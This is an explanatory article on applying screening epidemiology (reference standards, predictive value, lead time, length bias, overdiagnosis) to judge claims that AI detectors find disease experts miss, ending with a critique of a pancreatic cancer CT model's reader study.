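# Validating claims that an AI detects what human experts cannot, using the methods of screening epidemiology

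## What a detection claim asserts and how detection is measured

A superhuman detection claim is a claim that an artificial intelligence (AI) system finds something that qualified experts, given the same material, do not find. Researchers make such claims about tumours on scans and tissue slides, and more recently about flaws in software and mistakes in answer keys. Screening epidemiology is the study of what happens to people's health when doctors test large numbers of them for diseases that cause no symptoms yet. Researchers in this field have dealt for decades with tests that found more disease than doctors knew about, and their methods for judging whether such findings helped anyone also apply to AI.

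Suppose an AI marks a spot on a scan that three radiologists have called normal. All three may have missed a tumour, or the AI may be wrong. A fourth radiologist cannot settle the matter, because the claim being tested is that radiologists miss such tumours. This problem existed in medicine before AI. *Tarnished gold* (BMJ, 2012) points out that a test's "false positive" may be a real diagnosis that the old standard missed. *When Should a New Test Become the Current Reference Standard?* (Glasziou, Irwig and Deeks, 2008) attributes the difficulty to the lack of a perfect reference standard.

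*Retrospective Validation of a Resource-Aware Assistive AI Tool* tested software that reads prostate biopsies. Two specialist pathologists set the reference standard, judging that 109 of 150 slides contained cancer. The AI flagged all 109, while the consensus of 11 pathologists working without it identified 107. The AI also flagged three slides that the specialists had called benign, and the study counts these as errors. They probably are, but the only evidence for that is the specialists' opinion. Human experts could detect the two cancers the panel missed, since the specialists had identified them. The software did better than the panel, but this does not show that it can detect cancers no pathologist can.

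### Earlier, more, or invisible to people

News reports often treat different claims as the same. In early 2026 several outlets covered a Swedish trial in which radiologists read mammograms (breast X-rays) with AI assistance. *AI-assisted mammograms catch more hard-to-detect breast cancers, clinical trial shows* (HealthDay, 2026) reported a 29% rise in cancers detected at screening and a 12% fall in cancers diagnosed between screenings. *AI-supported breast screening improves cancer detection rate* (Burge, 2026) described better early detection and more cancers detected as if they were the same result.

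The claim that an AI finds disease earlier and the claim that it finds more disease differ in what would have happened without the AI. If it finds disease earlier, doctors would have diagnosed the same tumour in the same woman months or years later. If it finds more disease, the total number of diagnoses rises, and some of the additional tumours might never have been noticed. A rise in detection at a single round of screening is consistent with either claim.

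The third claim is that the AI detects a signal that people *cannot perceive*. One example is the claim made for REDMOD, a model that searches for pancreatic cancer on CT scans where radiologists see no tumour. This is easily confused with the weaker claim that an AI finds more cancers than radiologists because it catches visible signs they overlook when tired. A radiologist who is shown a sign she overlooked will usually agree at once that it is there. If the signal is imperceptible, she will still see nothing, so the claim has to be tested against evidence other than her reading of the scan.

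### Four questions, in order

Whichever claim is on the table, an evaluator has four things to find out:

1. **Is there a signal?** On cases it has never met, does the AI's output separate one group from another better than chance?
2. **Is it a signal of the target condition,** that is, of the disease, flaw or error that the detector is meant to find? The AI may have learned a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the data without being a sign of the condition. If the sickest patients all went through one hospital's scanner, the make of the scanner will do.
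3. **Would the condition have mattered?** Some real tumours never harm the person who carries them.
4. **Does acting on it help?** Treatment may work no better for being early, or may do damage of its own.

Success at one step does not guarantee success at the next. In genetic testing, a test's accuracy in detecting what it was designed to detect is called "analytic validity", and the National Academies' *An Evidence Framework for Genetic Testing* (2017) adds to the definition that such accuracy does not imply clinical significance. Fryback and Thornbury (1991), in *The efficacy of diagnostic imaging*, proposed six levels for evaluating scans: the technical quality of the image, its diagnostic accuracy, its effect on the doctor's thinking, its effect on the choice of treatment, its effect on the patient's health, and its cost to society. They argued that success at a lower level is necessary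 but not sufficient for success at a higher one.

A test can correctly detect a sign that predicts death and still lead to treatment that harms patients. Newman and Kohn (2018), in *Screening tests*, describe the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, in which doctors looked for extra heartbeats in people who had survived a heart attack. The extra beats were real and predicted sudden death, and drugs suppressed them, but the death rate among the treated patients was nearly three times as high as among the others.

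*Proposals for a Phased Evaluation of Medical Tests* (Lijmer, Leeflang and Bossuyt, 2009) compared 19 phased schemes and concluded that evaluation is cyclical in practice, so no one should treat the phases as a necessary sequence. That is a fair description of how researchers schedule their studies. A randomised trial that found fewer deaths would answer the fourth question directly and largely settle the other three. But few AI detectors have been tested in such a trial, and without one, answers to the third and fourth questions are unsupported if the second has not been answered.

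### Scoring a detector

The usual measures of detection speak to the first two questions. All of them start from a reference standard, the procedure whose result counts as the truth when someone scores the detector. Take 10,000 invented scans, and let the reference standard find the condition in 100 of them:

| | Condition present | Condition absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI flags the scan | 90 (true positives) | 990 (false positives) | 1,080 |
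| AI does not flag it | 10 (false negatives) | 8,910 (true negatives) | 8,920 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

*Sensitivity* is the share of cases with the target condition that the detector flags, here 90 of 100, or 90%. *Specificity* is the share of cases without the condition that it does not flag, here 8,910 of 9,900, which is also 90%. *Positive predictive value* is the share of flagged cases that have the condition, here 90 of 1,080, or about 8%. Eleven of every twelve people flagged therefore do not have the condition, even though sensitivity and specificity are both 90%.

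The reason is the rarity of the condition. Write prevalence for the share of the people tested who have it. Then

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

The top line counts the people whom the AI flags correctly, and the bottom line adds those whom it flags by mistake. When few people have the condition, the healthy are so numerous that even a small error rate among them swamps the true cases. Keep the invented AI exactly as it is and change only the population:

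| Share of people with the condition | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 90% |
| 1 in 10 | 50% |
| 1 in 100 | 8.3% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.9% |

Real screening falls near the bottom of that table. *Assessment of cancer screening* (Marcus, 2019) gives figures for almost 1.8 million American mammograms from women in their fifties. Sensitivity was 82% and specificity 91%, but only 4% of the women with a positive mammogram had breast cancer, with about 7,000 true positives and 165,000 false ones. Even if a test reached 99% on both measures, which no cancer screening test has, only a third of its positives would be true at a typical cancer prevalence of 5 in 1,000.

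This is a reason to be careful with results from stored cases, because researchers usually include a high proportion of diseased cases in their collections. In the prostate study, nearly three slides in four were malignant, and 97% of the AI's flags were correct. If only one slide in a hundred held cancer, the same sensitivity and specificity would make 12% of its flags correct.

Most detectors produce a score, and someone has to choose the cut-off above which a case is flagged. For the PSA test, a blood test for prostate cancer, American doctors usually use a cut-off of 4 nanograms per millilitre, while parts of Europe use 3. A lower cut-off catches more cancers but raises more false alarms. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows this trade-off by plotting sensitivity against the false positive rate, which is one minus specificity, for every possible cut-off. The area under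 the curve is the chance that a randomly chosen case with the condition scores higher than a randomly chosen case without it. It is 0.5 for a detector that guesses and 1.0 for a perfect one. The area does not depend on prevalence, so even when it is excellent, most of a detector's flags can be false alarms if the condition is rare.

The curve also shows that an AI can "find what experts miss" simply by flagging more cases. The prostate software caught two more cancers than the pathologists' consensus, but it raised three false alarms to the consensus's two. With numbers that small, the software may simply have had a lower threshold for flagging, without being any better at distinguishing cancer. A fair comparison matches the two on specificity and compares their sensitivity, or matches them on sensitivity and compares their specificity.

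The reference standard defines the columns of the first table. White, Langendam and colleagues, in *When and how to replace a new reference standard for medical tests*, define it as the best available test or test strategy, and add that it is rarely perfectly accurate. For most purposes a few errors in the standard do little harm. Lijmer and colleagues note that they become serious when people think the new test is better than the standard, because each true discovery is then counted as a false positive. Researchers often respond by asking more experts. In *Artificial Intelligence-Based Triage and Diagnostic Support for Gastric Biopsies*, a study in the Welsh health service, at least two expert pathologists discussed every case in which the AI and the original report disagreed, and ordered further laboratory tests where they saw a clinical need. This protects patients, but it is a weak test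 of superhuman detection wherever the decision depends on what the experts can see on the slide. The opposite mistake is to include the AI in the standard. A commentary on a study of pet X-rays, *Comparison of radiological interpretation made by veterinary radiologists*, objects that the software's own answers went into the consensus that defined the truth, so the software was partly graded against its own output.

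### Testing people who feel well

Screening means looking for disease in people who have no known symptoms of it. *Principles and Practice of Screening for Disease* (Wilson and Jungner, 1968) adopted the classic definition, which dates from a 1951 American conference, for the World Health Organization. Under this definition, quick tests divide people who seem healthy into those likely to have a disease and those unlikely to have it. A positive result is not a diagnosis, and the definition requires a doctor to examine everyone who gets one.

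Diagnosis, unlike screening, starts with a sick person who wants to know the cause of the symptoms. The disease is fairly likely to be present, and it already matters because it has made the person ill. That answers the third of the four questions, which screening leaves open. Screening also reaches far more people. *A short guide to cancer screening* (WHO Regional Office for Europe, 2022) estimates that thousands of people are screened for roughly every one whom doctors would examine because of symptoms. Most of those screened do not have cancer, and testing can harm them with no chance of benefit. For this reason, *Methodologic Overview of Screening Studies* (Lee, 2023) sets a higher burden of proof for screening than for diagnosis or treatment.

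An AI can turn a diagnostic scan into a screening test without anyone deciding that it should. *Overdiagnosis in Cancer* (Welch and Black, 2010) counts any effort to detect cancer in people without symptoms of it as screening. On that view, software that checks every abdominal CT scan for early pancreatic cancer is screening, even if the patient came in with kidney stones.

*Lead time* is how much earlier a disease is diagnosed because of screening. *Overdiagnosis* is the detection of a real abnormality that would never have caused symptoms or death. The *preclinical detectable phase* is the period in which a test can find a disease that causes no symptoms yet, so it depends on the test as well as the disease. Marcus notes that some lung tumours show up on a CT scan but not on a chest X-ray. An AI that detects fainter signs would make the phase start even earlier. Whether that helps depends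 on what Lee calls the critical point, before which treatment works better. Screening is futile if this point passes before the test can find the disease, and unnecessary if it comes after symptoms appear.

Overdiagnosis is easily confused with a false positive. After a false positive, further tests show that the patient has no cancer, though the patient has had some worry and perhaps a needle biopsy. An overdiagnosed patient does have a tumour that meets the pathologist's criteria for cancer, but it would never have caused harm. It may never grow, or it may grow so slowly that the patient dies of something else first. Welch and Black note that even a fast-growing cancer can be overdiagnosed if the test finds it when it is very small, or in someone with little time left to live. Adamson, in *AI Could Aid Cancer Diagnosis, but Caution Is Needed*, warns that machine learning able to find tumours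 at their earliest stages also risks finding malignancies that would never have done any harm.

The accuracy measures improve when that risk is realised. In Lee's worked example, a test flags 270 of 1,000 people, and 90 of the 270 have the disease. If 50 of the other 180 turn out to have harmless disease, which a biopsy confirms as real, they move from the false positives to the true positives. Sensitivity rises from 90% to 93%, specificity from 80% to 85%, and positive predictive value from 33% to 52%, although nobody is healthier. The figures would change in exactly the same way if those 50 people had lethal tumours that every expert had overlooked.

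Epidemiologists learned to distrust detection counts from cases where the counts did not fit the death rates. Welch and Black describe a Japanese programme that began screening for lung cancer with CT. The first round found almost ten times as many cancers as chest X-rays had previously found in the same population. By the end of three years, the detection rate was about 11 per 1,000 in smokers and 10 per 1,000 in people who had never smoked, yet smokers are at least 15 times as likely to die of lung cancer as people who have never smoked. The rates rest on only 60 cancers, but chance is unlikely to explain so large a mismatch. The most likely explanation is that many of the tumours, especially those in never-smokers, were not the kind that kills. Such tumours can be very common. When pathologists in Finland examined the thyroid glands of 101 people at autopsy, they found at least one small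 cancer in 36% of them, although thyroid cancer kills or spreads in only roughly one person in a thousand. When small cancers are this common, a detector will find more of them each time its sensitivity improves.

Many doctors still take a higher number of detected cancers as proof that screening is beneficial. The National Cancer Institute's *Crunching Numbers* describes a survey of 412 American primary care doctors, about half of whom thought that finding more cancers in a screened group than in an unscreened one showed that the test saved lives. Some physicians reject overdiagnosis altogether. Grannis (2026) opens *The myth of cancer overdiagnosis* by quoting a colleague who calls it a myth. Researchers now mostly argue about how common overdiagnosis is. The argument persists partly because a doctor could recognise an overdiagnosed cancer only by leaving it untreated until the patient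 died of something else. Hardly anyone leaves a diagnosed cancer untreated, so the harmless ones are recorded as cures.

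## Theory: how early detection can look better than it is

The survival rate goes up when doctors record harmless cancers as cures. Catalog of Bias' *Lead time bias* notes that doctors and patients often hear the benefits of early detection described as longer survival, and cites a survey in which 76% of 297 primary care doctors took better survival as evidence that a screening test works. Better survival is weak evidence of this because it can rise substantially without anyone living longer.

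Survival and mortality are measured in different groups of people. *Survival* is the share of diagnosed people who are still alive some fixed time after diagnosis, usually five or ten years. *Mortality* is the number of deaths from the disease in a whole population, most of whom never had it. Screening changes who receives a diagnosis and when, so it changes survival directly. It changes mortality only if it prevents or causes deaths. Newman and Kohn advise readers to be immediately suspicious of any study that measures the benefit of screening by survival.

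### Lead time

Suppose a man will die of cancer at 70. Without screening, he develops symptoms at 67, is diagnosed and lives three more years. With screening, a scan finds the tumour when he is 60. Treatment doesn't help and he still dies at 70, but he has now survived ten years after diagnosis. If every patient were like him, screening would raise five-year survival from 0% to 100% without lengthening anyone's life.

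Lead time also distorts the figures when screening works. Suppose treatment at 60 postpones his death to 72. His survival rises from three years to twelve, but only two of the nine additional years are extra life, and the other seven are lead time. To measure the real gain, researchers have to count survival from a date that screening cannot change. In a randomised trial, they can use the day they assigned each person to a group.

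Observational studies usually have no such moment. In an example from Catalog of Bias, Badgwell and colleagues grouped American women aged 80 or over with breast cancer by their use of mammography in the five years before diagnosis. Five-year survival from breast cancer was 82% among women who had no mammograms, 88% among irregular users and 94% among regular users. Berry and colleagues replied that lead time alone would produce a difference in this direction. Healthier women are also more likely to go for screening, as Badgwell and colleagues acknowledged. The three percentages cannot show how much of the gap, if any, was due to earlier treatment.

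### Length bias

Someone who arrives at a bus stop at a random moment is more likely to do so during a long gap between buses than a short one, because the long gaps take up more of the day. The biostatistician Marvin Zelen uses this comparison in a chapter of *Probability, Statistics and Modelling in Public Health* (Nikulin, Commenges and Huber, 2006). The passenger corresponds to a screening test, and the gap to the sojourn time, which is the length of a tumour's preclinical detectable phase.

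Write x for a tumour's sojourn time, f(x) for the distribution of sojourn times among all the tumours that arise, μ for their mean and σ for their standard deviation. A single screen catches a tumour only if the screening day falls within its sojourn time, so the chance of catching it is proportional to x. Among detected tumours, the distribution is therefore proportional to x f(x). Dividing by μ makes the total equal one:

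distribution among detected tumours = x f(x) ÷ μ

The mean of this distribution is the average of x² among all tumours, divided by μ. Since the average of x² equals μ² + σ²,

mean sojourn time of detected tumours = μ + σ² ÷ μ

The second term is zero only if all tumours have the same sojourn time. Models of screening often assume that sojourn times follow an exponential distribution, in which many tumours have short sojourn times and a few have very long ones. The standard deviation of an exponential distribution equals its mean, so the detected tumours have a mean sojourn time of 2μ, twice the mean for all tumours.

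An example with two kinds of tumour shows where the excess comes from. Each year, 100 tumours arise that spend one year in the detectable phase before causing symptoms, and another 100 arise that spend four years there. The number of each kind present on any day is the number arising each year multiplied by the time spent in that phase, called the sojourn time. *A note on the catch-up time method* describes this relation as long known.

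| | One-year tumours | Four-year tumours | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arising each year | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Detectable on the day of the screen | 100 | 400 | 500 |
| Share of all tumours that arise | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Share of tumours that a perfect test finds | 20% | 80% | 100% |

The average sojourn time is 2.5 years among all tumours and 3.4 years among those the test finds. With a standard deviation of 1.5 years, the formula also gives 2.5 + 1.5² ÷ 2.5 = 3.4 years.

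This affects survival if tumours that grow slowly before symptoms also tend to grow slowly afterwards. Suppose that, regardless of treatment, one-year tumours kill two years after symptoms begin and four-year tumours kill after eight. Without screening, patients live for an average of five years after diagnosis. Patients whose tumours the test finds would live for an average of 6.8 years after symptoms begin, because four in five of them have the slow kind. The test also finds tumours, on average, halfway through their sojourn time, which adds 1.7 years of lead time. Average survival after diagnosis is then 8.5 years instead of five, with length bias accounting for 1.8 years of the difference and lead time for 1.7.

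The bias is larger when these patients are compared with those whose cancers appear after a negative screen. In this example, every cancer that causes symptoms in the next four years is a one-year tumour that arose after the screen. Those patients live for two years, against 8.5 for the patients with screen-detected cancers, although early treatment has helped no one. More frequent testing reduces the bias. If the same perfect test takes place every year, it also finds all the one-year tumours, and from the second round onwards it finds the two kinds in equal numbers.

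Roso-Llorach, Forné and colleagues (2014), in *Assessing the impact of early detection biases on breast cancer survival*, simulated the lives of 100,000 Catalan women to estimate the size of these effects. In one set of runs, screening had no effect on when women died. With a mammogram every two years from age 50 to 68, and a moderate link between how fast a tumour progressed before and after symptoms, median survival after diagnosis was 16.5 years for women with screen-detected cancers, compared with about 10.6 years without screening. Lead time accounted for 4.5 years of the difference and length bias for 1.4. Length bias was smaller with yearly mammograms, and close to zero when the researchers removed that link.

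### Overdiagnosis and shifting stages

Newman and Kohn describe overdiagnosis as length bias in which the symptom-free phase lasts for the rest of the patient's life. Duffy and Parmar (2013) describe it in terms of lead time, counting a case as overdiagnosed if its lead time exceeds the patient's remaining years.

Suppose that doctors diagnose 1,000 progressive cancers, and that ten years later 600 of the patients have died of the disease and 400 are alive. Ten-year survival is 40%. A new test then finds the same 1,000 cancers and 2,000 harmless ones. The harmless ones kill nobody, so 2,400 of 3,000 patients are alive after ten years, and survival has doubled to 80%. There are still 600 deaths. In general,

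survival = 1 − deaths ÷ (progressive cases + harmless cases)

and anyone who can find enough harmless cases can bring survival as close to 100% as they like. The figure can even improve while screening does harm. If treating the 2,000 harmless tumours killed 50 people, survival would still be 78%, far above the original 40%.

Counting harmless cancers also changes stage figures, which describe how far cancers have spread at diagnosis. If 500 of the original 1,000 cancers were advanced, the advanced share falls from 50% to 17% when the harmless ones are included, even though the same number of people have advanced disease. Lee therefore recommends comparing the rate of each stage in the population instead of its percentage among diagnosed cases.

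A better detector can also raise the survival rate within each stage by moving patients from one stage to another. Newman and Kohn call this stage migration bias. For example, a study might include 100 patients with apparently early cancer, 30 of whom have cancer that has spread too little for the old scan to show. Half of those 30 will survive, as will 90% of the other 70. Another 100 patients have advanced cancer, and 20 of them will survive. Survival is therefore 78% in the early group and 20% in the advanced group. If a more sensitive scan reveals the hidden spread, doctors reclassify the 30 patients as advanced. Survival rises to 90% in the early group, which has lost its worst cases, and to 27% in the advanced group, which has gained patients with better survival than its previous average. The same 98 of the 200 patients survive under either scan. An AI can produce this result by improving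 staging alone, without finding any new patients.

### Correcting for lead time

Researchers cannot observe a patient's lead time, because doctors treat the cancers they find, so no one learns when symptoms would have appeared. Statisticians instead estimate lead time with a model and subtract the estimate from the patient's survival time after diagnosis.

Most of the models derive from *On the theory of screening for chronic diseases* (Zelen and Feinleib, 1969). *Fitting a Model of the Mortality Reductions Produced by One/Several Rounds* (Hanley, Liu and Saarela, 2016) reproduces its opening page. Zelen and Feinleib divided life into three states: free of the disease, preclinical (diseased without symptoms) and clinical. They assumed that everyone in the preclinical state would eventually reach the clinical state unless the disease was found and treated first, and they separately examined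 a version in which some people never reach it. They knew of few chronic diseases for which unambiguous evidence showed that early detection had improved patients' prospects.

The model needs a distribution of sojourn times, and researchers usually choose the exponential. Under this distribution, a preclinical tumour has the same chance of causing symptoms in the coming year however long it has already been detectable. If symptoms arise at rate λ, the mean sojourn time is 1 ÷ λ. The time from the screen to the first symptoms has the same distribution as the full sojourn time of a new tumour, so the mean lead time is also 1 ÷ λ, the full mean sojourn time. This agrees with the result for length bias, because detected tumours have a mean sojourn time of 2 ÷ λ and the screen falls on average halfway through.

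Duffy and colleagues turned this into a correction for individual patients in 2008. For a patient who is still alive t years after a screen found the cancer,

expected lead time = (1 − e^(−λt)) ÷ λ

Her symptoms might not have appeared yet even without screening, so only the part of the lead time that falls within the t years counts. The formula averages that part over all possible lead times. If the patient died of the cancer after t years, her symptoms must have come before her death. The average then includes only lead times shorter than t:

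expected lead time = 1 ÷ λ − t × e^(−λt) ÷ (1 − e^(−λt))

de Munck, Eijkelboom and colleagues (2023), in *Method of primary breast cancer detection and the disease-free interval*, applied the correction to Dutch women with breast cancer, using a mean sojourn time of 4.3 years. Take a woman who is well ten years after a screen found her cancer. With λ = 1 ÷ 4.3, her expected lead time is 4.3 × (1 − e^(−10 ÷ 4.3)), or 3.9 years, so her corrected follow-up is 6.1 years. After five years of follow-up, the correction would leave her only two. If she had died of the cancer at ten years, the second formula would give a lead time of 3.2 years and a corrected survival of 6.8.

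Correcting for lead time removed about half of the apparent advantage. Before the correction, women with screen-detected cancers had a 44% lower risk of a recurrence or a new breast cancer at any given time than women whose cancers were found in other ways. After it, their risk was 23% lower. De Munck and colleagues conclude that the women with screen-detected cancers really did do better. They may be right, but the calculation does not show that early detection was the reason, because it does not correct for length bias.

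*A stochastic model for calibrating the survival benefit* corrects for both biases, using data from a Swedish screening trial and the programme that followed it. Before correction, the data showed a 57% reduction in deaths from breast cancer among women with screen-detected tumours. After correction, the reduction was 30%. About 12 percentage points of the difference came from lead time and 15 from length bias, so correcting for lead time alone would have left more than half of the error in these data.

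### When the assumptions fail

All these corrections depend on a sojourn time that nobody has observed. *Review of sojourn time calculation models used in breast cancer screening* (Cheung, Hutton and Brettschneider, 2017) explains that observing it would mean leaving cancers untreated, which would be unethical. Researchers infer it from the numbers of cancers found at and between screens, and their estimates differ.

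Schumann, Hadwiger and colleagues (2024), in *Lead-Time Corrected Effect on Breast Cancer Survival in Germany*, compared the death rate of women with screen-detected breast cancer with that of women diagnosed because of symptoms. The ratio was 0.23, or a 77% lower death rate for screen-detected cancer, a figure they call obviously biased. Correcting for lead time raised the ratio to 0.36, and also adjusting for age, stage and tumour grade raised it to 0.84. This final ratio depended on the assumed sojourn times, which were nearly four years. With other published estimates, it ranged from 0.73, for sojourn times of about three years or less, to 0.90 for 4.6 years, a result compatible with no benefit from screening.

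Adjusting for stage is also a problem. Screening is supposed to help by finding cancers at an earlier stage, so comparing only women at the same stage removes part of any real benefit along with the bias. Schumann and colleagues note that their result is in line with the 19% fall in mortality in a review of randomised trials. This is weak support, because the trials compared deaths among all women invited or not invited to screening, while the German study compared deaths among women already diagnosed.

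The exponential shape is a separate assumption. Cheung and colleagues trace its popularity to its simple mathematics and to an early analysis of an American trial, in which it fitted better than the alternatives tried. The correction removes too much if real sojourn times vary less than the exponential implies, and too little if they vary more. In the example with one-year and four-year tumours, where they vary less, the true mean lead time was 1.7 years, but an analyst who assumed an exponential distribution with the same 2.5-year mean would subtract up to 2.5 years from each patient's survival. The error can also differ between patients. According to research that Schumann and colleagues cite, the method of Duffy and colleagues works well for small tumours but subtracts too much from the survival of women with larger ones.

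Of the formula's assumptions, the one that every tumour progresses causes the most error when it is false. A harmless tumour would never have caused symptoms, so all the time after its detection is lead time, and a correct adjustment would subtract all of it. For a woman who is well ten years after a harmless tumour was detected, the formula instead leaves 6.1 years of cancer survival. Each overdiagnosed patient therefore inflates the corrected survival of the screened group. Cheung and colleagues consider the assumption probably invalid, because some cancers shrink and others never cause symptoms.

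One study of English patients, *What might explain deprivation-specific differences in the excess hazard of breast cancer*, tried to remove such cases. The researchers drew lead times at random for each woman and excluded her if the lead time was longer than her recorded survival or her life expectancy. This is better than ignoring the problem, but the draws come from the same exponential model, with an assumed mean sojourn time of four years. If dormant tumours are more common than that model implies, the procedure will miss most of them.

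### What a more sensitive detector does

Suppose each tumour doubles in volume at a constant rate, and an AI can detect it at half the diameter that radiologists need. Half the diameter means one-eighth of the volume, so the AI can detect the tumour three doublings earlier. That is 150 days earlier if the tumour doubles every 50 days, but 1,200 days, or more than three years, if it doubles every 400 days. Better sensitivity therefore adds the most warning time for the slowest-growing tumours.

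Suppose the new detector in the earlier example doubles both sojourn times, so that the fast tumours are detectable for two years and the slow ones for eight. A first screen now finds 1,000 tumours instead of 500. Mean lead time doubles to 3.4 years, and average survival after diagnosis rises from 8.5 years to 10.2. The developer could truthfully announce that the AI finds twice as many cancers and that its patients survive 20% longer after diagnosis, although every patient dies on the same day as before. The increase in detection would not last, because only 200 tumours arise each year, so yearly screening with either detector would find about 200 after the first round.

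Length bias also grows if the detector reveals a kind of tumour that was previously invisible. Suppose 100 tumours arise each year that only the new detector can find, and that they remain detectable for 20 years before causing symptoms. On the first screening day there are 2,000 of them, twice as many as all the other tumours together. Many people with these tumours will die of something else before they have symptoms, so their tumours are overdiagnosed.

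A longer lead time also turns some dangerous tumours into overdiagnosed ones, because the patient has more time to die of something else before symptoms appear. If a patient has a 3% chance each year of dying from another cause, a cancer found two years before symptoms has about a 6% chance of never causing any. The same cancer found eight years before symptoms has a 22% chance.

The usual corrections help little with a new detector, because sojourn time depends on what the detector can detect. Schumann and colleagues applied their correction only to cancers found by screening mammography, partly because the published sojourn times came from mammography. If an AI doubled the mean sojourn time from 4.3 years to 8.6, a woman who is still well at ten years of follow-up should have a corrected follow-up of 4.1 years, but an analyst using the old figure would give her 6.1.

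Researchers could estimate a new sojourn time by dividing the detection rate at a first screen by the yearly incidence without screening. If the first screen finds 8 cancers per 1,000 people and 2 per 1,000 would appear each year without screening, the estimate is four years. If an AI finds 16 per 1,000, the estimate becomes eight years. This is right if the AI detects the same cancers much earlier, but the AI would also find 16 if it detected the original 8 no earlier than before, plus 8 harmless tumours. *Statistical analysis of early cancer diagnosis requires new methods* points out that more sensitive methods lower the threshold of detection, while the usual models do not allow tumours to disappear by themselves.

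Researchers can sometimes measure lead time directly. For example, they can test the blood of people who have finished cancer treatment for tumour DNA, and record how long after a positive test the cancer returns. *Common analysis pitfalls in longitudinal ctDNA studies* finds that studies often take the median only among patients who have relapsed. In its example, five of seven patients with positive tests relapsed, after a median of 6.4 months, and two had not relapsed when the study ended at ten months. Including those two raises the median to 7.9 months, so leaving them out understates how early the test gives warning. It also excludes patients whose positive results may have been false, since some people who have not relapsed may never do so.

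### Why finding a disease early may not help

Even if an AI's detections are all correct and early, a patient benefits only if Lee's critical point, after which treatment works less well, falls between detection and symptoms. Suppose, for simplicity, that treatment cures everyone before that point and nobody after it. If a test can find a man's tumour at 60 and symptoms would appear at 67, early detection helps him only if he reaches the critical point between those ages.

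| Critical point | Treatment at 60 | Treatment at 67 | Effect of early detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age 58 | Fails | Fails | None, as the cancer is already incurable |
| Age 64 | Cures | Fails | Saves his life |
| Age 68 | Cures | Cures | None, as the cancer is just as treatable later |
| None, as the tumour is harmless | Not needed | Never happens | None, apart from any harm from treatment |

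The best argument for a more sensitive detector concerns the man whose critical point comes at 58. If an AI found his tumour at 57, he could be cured. This is a serious possibility for cancers that spread before any existing test can find them, and the biases described above do not rule it out. However, the AI will also bring forward the diagnosis of cancers that were already curable, which does not help those patients. The benefit can shrink as treatment improves, because a drug that cures cancers at a later stage moves the critical point later. A test that once saved lives may then only bring the diagnosis forward.

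A screening programme will find a mixture of these cases. Suppose it finds 100 cancers, of which 20 are harmless, 30 are already incurable, 35 would still have been curable when symptoms appeared, and 15 are curable only because the test found them early. Without screening, doctors would have diagnosed the 80 dangerous cancers and cured 35 of them, or 44%. With screening, 70 of the 100 patients survive, or 70%, but only 15 of them survive because of the programme.

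Another programme might find the same 80 dangerous cancers and 70 harmless ones, but prevent no deaths. Doctors still cure 35 of the 80. Adding the 70 people who were never in danger gives 105 survivors among 150 patients, so survival again rises from 44% to 70%. Nobody could tell the two programmes apart by their survival rates, even though 30 people die of cancer under the one that saves lives and 45 under the one that does not.

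## Comparisons with experts on stored scans

Most of the evidence for AI systems that search for invisible tumours comes from reader studies, not from data on patients' survival. In a reader study, experts and an AI judge the same stored cases, and the researchers already know each patient's later outcome. Knowing the outcomes partly solves the problem that experts cannot settle a claim about what experts miss. If a woman developed cancer a year after three radiologists called her scan normal, her diagnosis is evidence about the scan that does not depend on another radiologist's opinion.

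*Next-generation AI for visually occult pancreatic cancer detection* (Mukherjee, Antony and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of this kind on REDMOD, the Mayo Clinic's model for detecting pancreatic cancer. The researchers used CT scans from 219 people who were later diagnosed with pancreatic ductal adenocarcinoma, the most common form of the disease. Doctors had ordered the scans for other reasons, 3 to 36 months before the diagnosis, and radiologists had reported them as normal. The controls were 1,243 people who had no pancreatic cancer for at least three years after their scans. The researchers trained the model on 969 of the scans and tested it on the other 493, 63 from future cancer patients and 430 from controls.

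The software first outlines the pancreas and calculates 968 measurements of its texture and brightness. The researchers kept the 40 that carried the most information with the least overlap, and combined two statistical methods to turn them into a score, according to The ASCO Post's *AI Model Enables Earlier Detection of Pancreatic Cancer on Routine CT Scans*. Nine in ten of the 40 come from filtered copies of the image that separate fine patterns from coarse ones. Using unfiltered measurements lowered the area under the ROC curve from 0.82 to 0.74. Hall (2026), in *Can a Radiomic AI Model Facilitate Earlier CT Detection*, adds that the researchers had no visible tumour to train the model on, so REDMOD assesses the whole gland. A flag means that the pancreas resembles those of people later diagnosed with cancer, but it doesn't show doctors where in the pancreas to look.

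REDMOD flagged 46 of the 63 future cancers in the test set (73.0%), with a specificity of 81.1%. Two radiologists who read the scans without knowing the outcomes flagged 38.9% on average. The median time between scan and diagnosis was 475 days. On scans taken more than two years before diagnosis, REDMOD flagged 68.0% of the cancers and the radiologists flagged 23.0%. However, GI & Hepatology News' *AI model flags pancreatic cancer on CT* reports that the researchers cautioned that few cases were this early. A quarter of all 219 patients had such early scans, so the test set probably contained about 16 such patients.

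The other figures are also less precise than they look. The published 95% confidence interval for the area under the curve is 0.81 to 0.83. A standard formula gives about 0.75 to 0.89 for a sample with only 63 cancers, so the published interval probably reflects a smaller source of variation than the choice of patients. The researchers also tested REDMOD on two outside collections, but they measured only its specificity, which was 81.3% among 539 people and 87.5% among 80. The sensitivity of 73.0% is therefore based only on the 63 patients.

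Sensitivity may well differ in other collections of scans. Khan, Belhaj and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Pancreatic Cancer*, describe two earlier models that also looked for cancer on scans that seemed normal. Their areas under the curve were 0.98 and 0.91, against REDMOD's 0.82. REDMOD's test set had a lower share of cancers, but that alone cannot explain the difference, because the area does not depend on prevalence. REDMOD's scans may have been more varied, or its test more careful. Either way, a result from one collection of scans does not reliably predict the result from another.

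### Unequal thresholds

A more serious problem with the comparison is that REDMOD had a lower threshold for flagging scans than the radiologists did. Live Science's *New AI model spots pancreatic cancer up to 3 years earlier* gives the radiologists' average specificity as 92.2%, which means they flagged about 8% of the people without cancer, while REDMOD flagged about 19%. Some of REDMOD's lead in the headline comparison of 73.0% with 38.9% therefore comes from flagging more scans.

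To estimate roughly how much this could matter, suppose a radiologist with average results keeps all her flags and adds scans at random until she, too, has flagged 18.9% of the controls. She would have to flag 12% of the scans she had previously passed, which would raise her sensitivity from 38.9% to about 46%.

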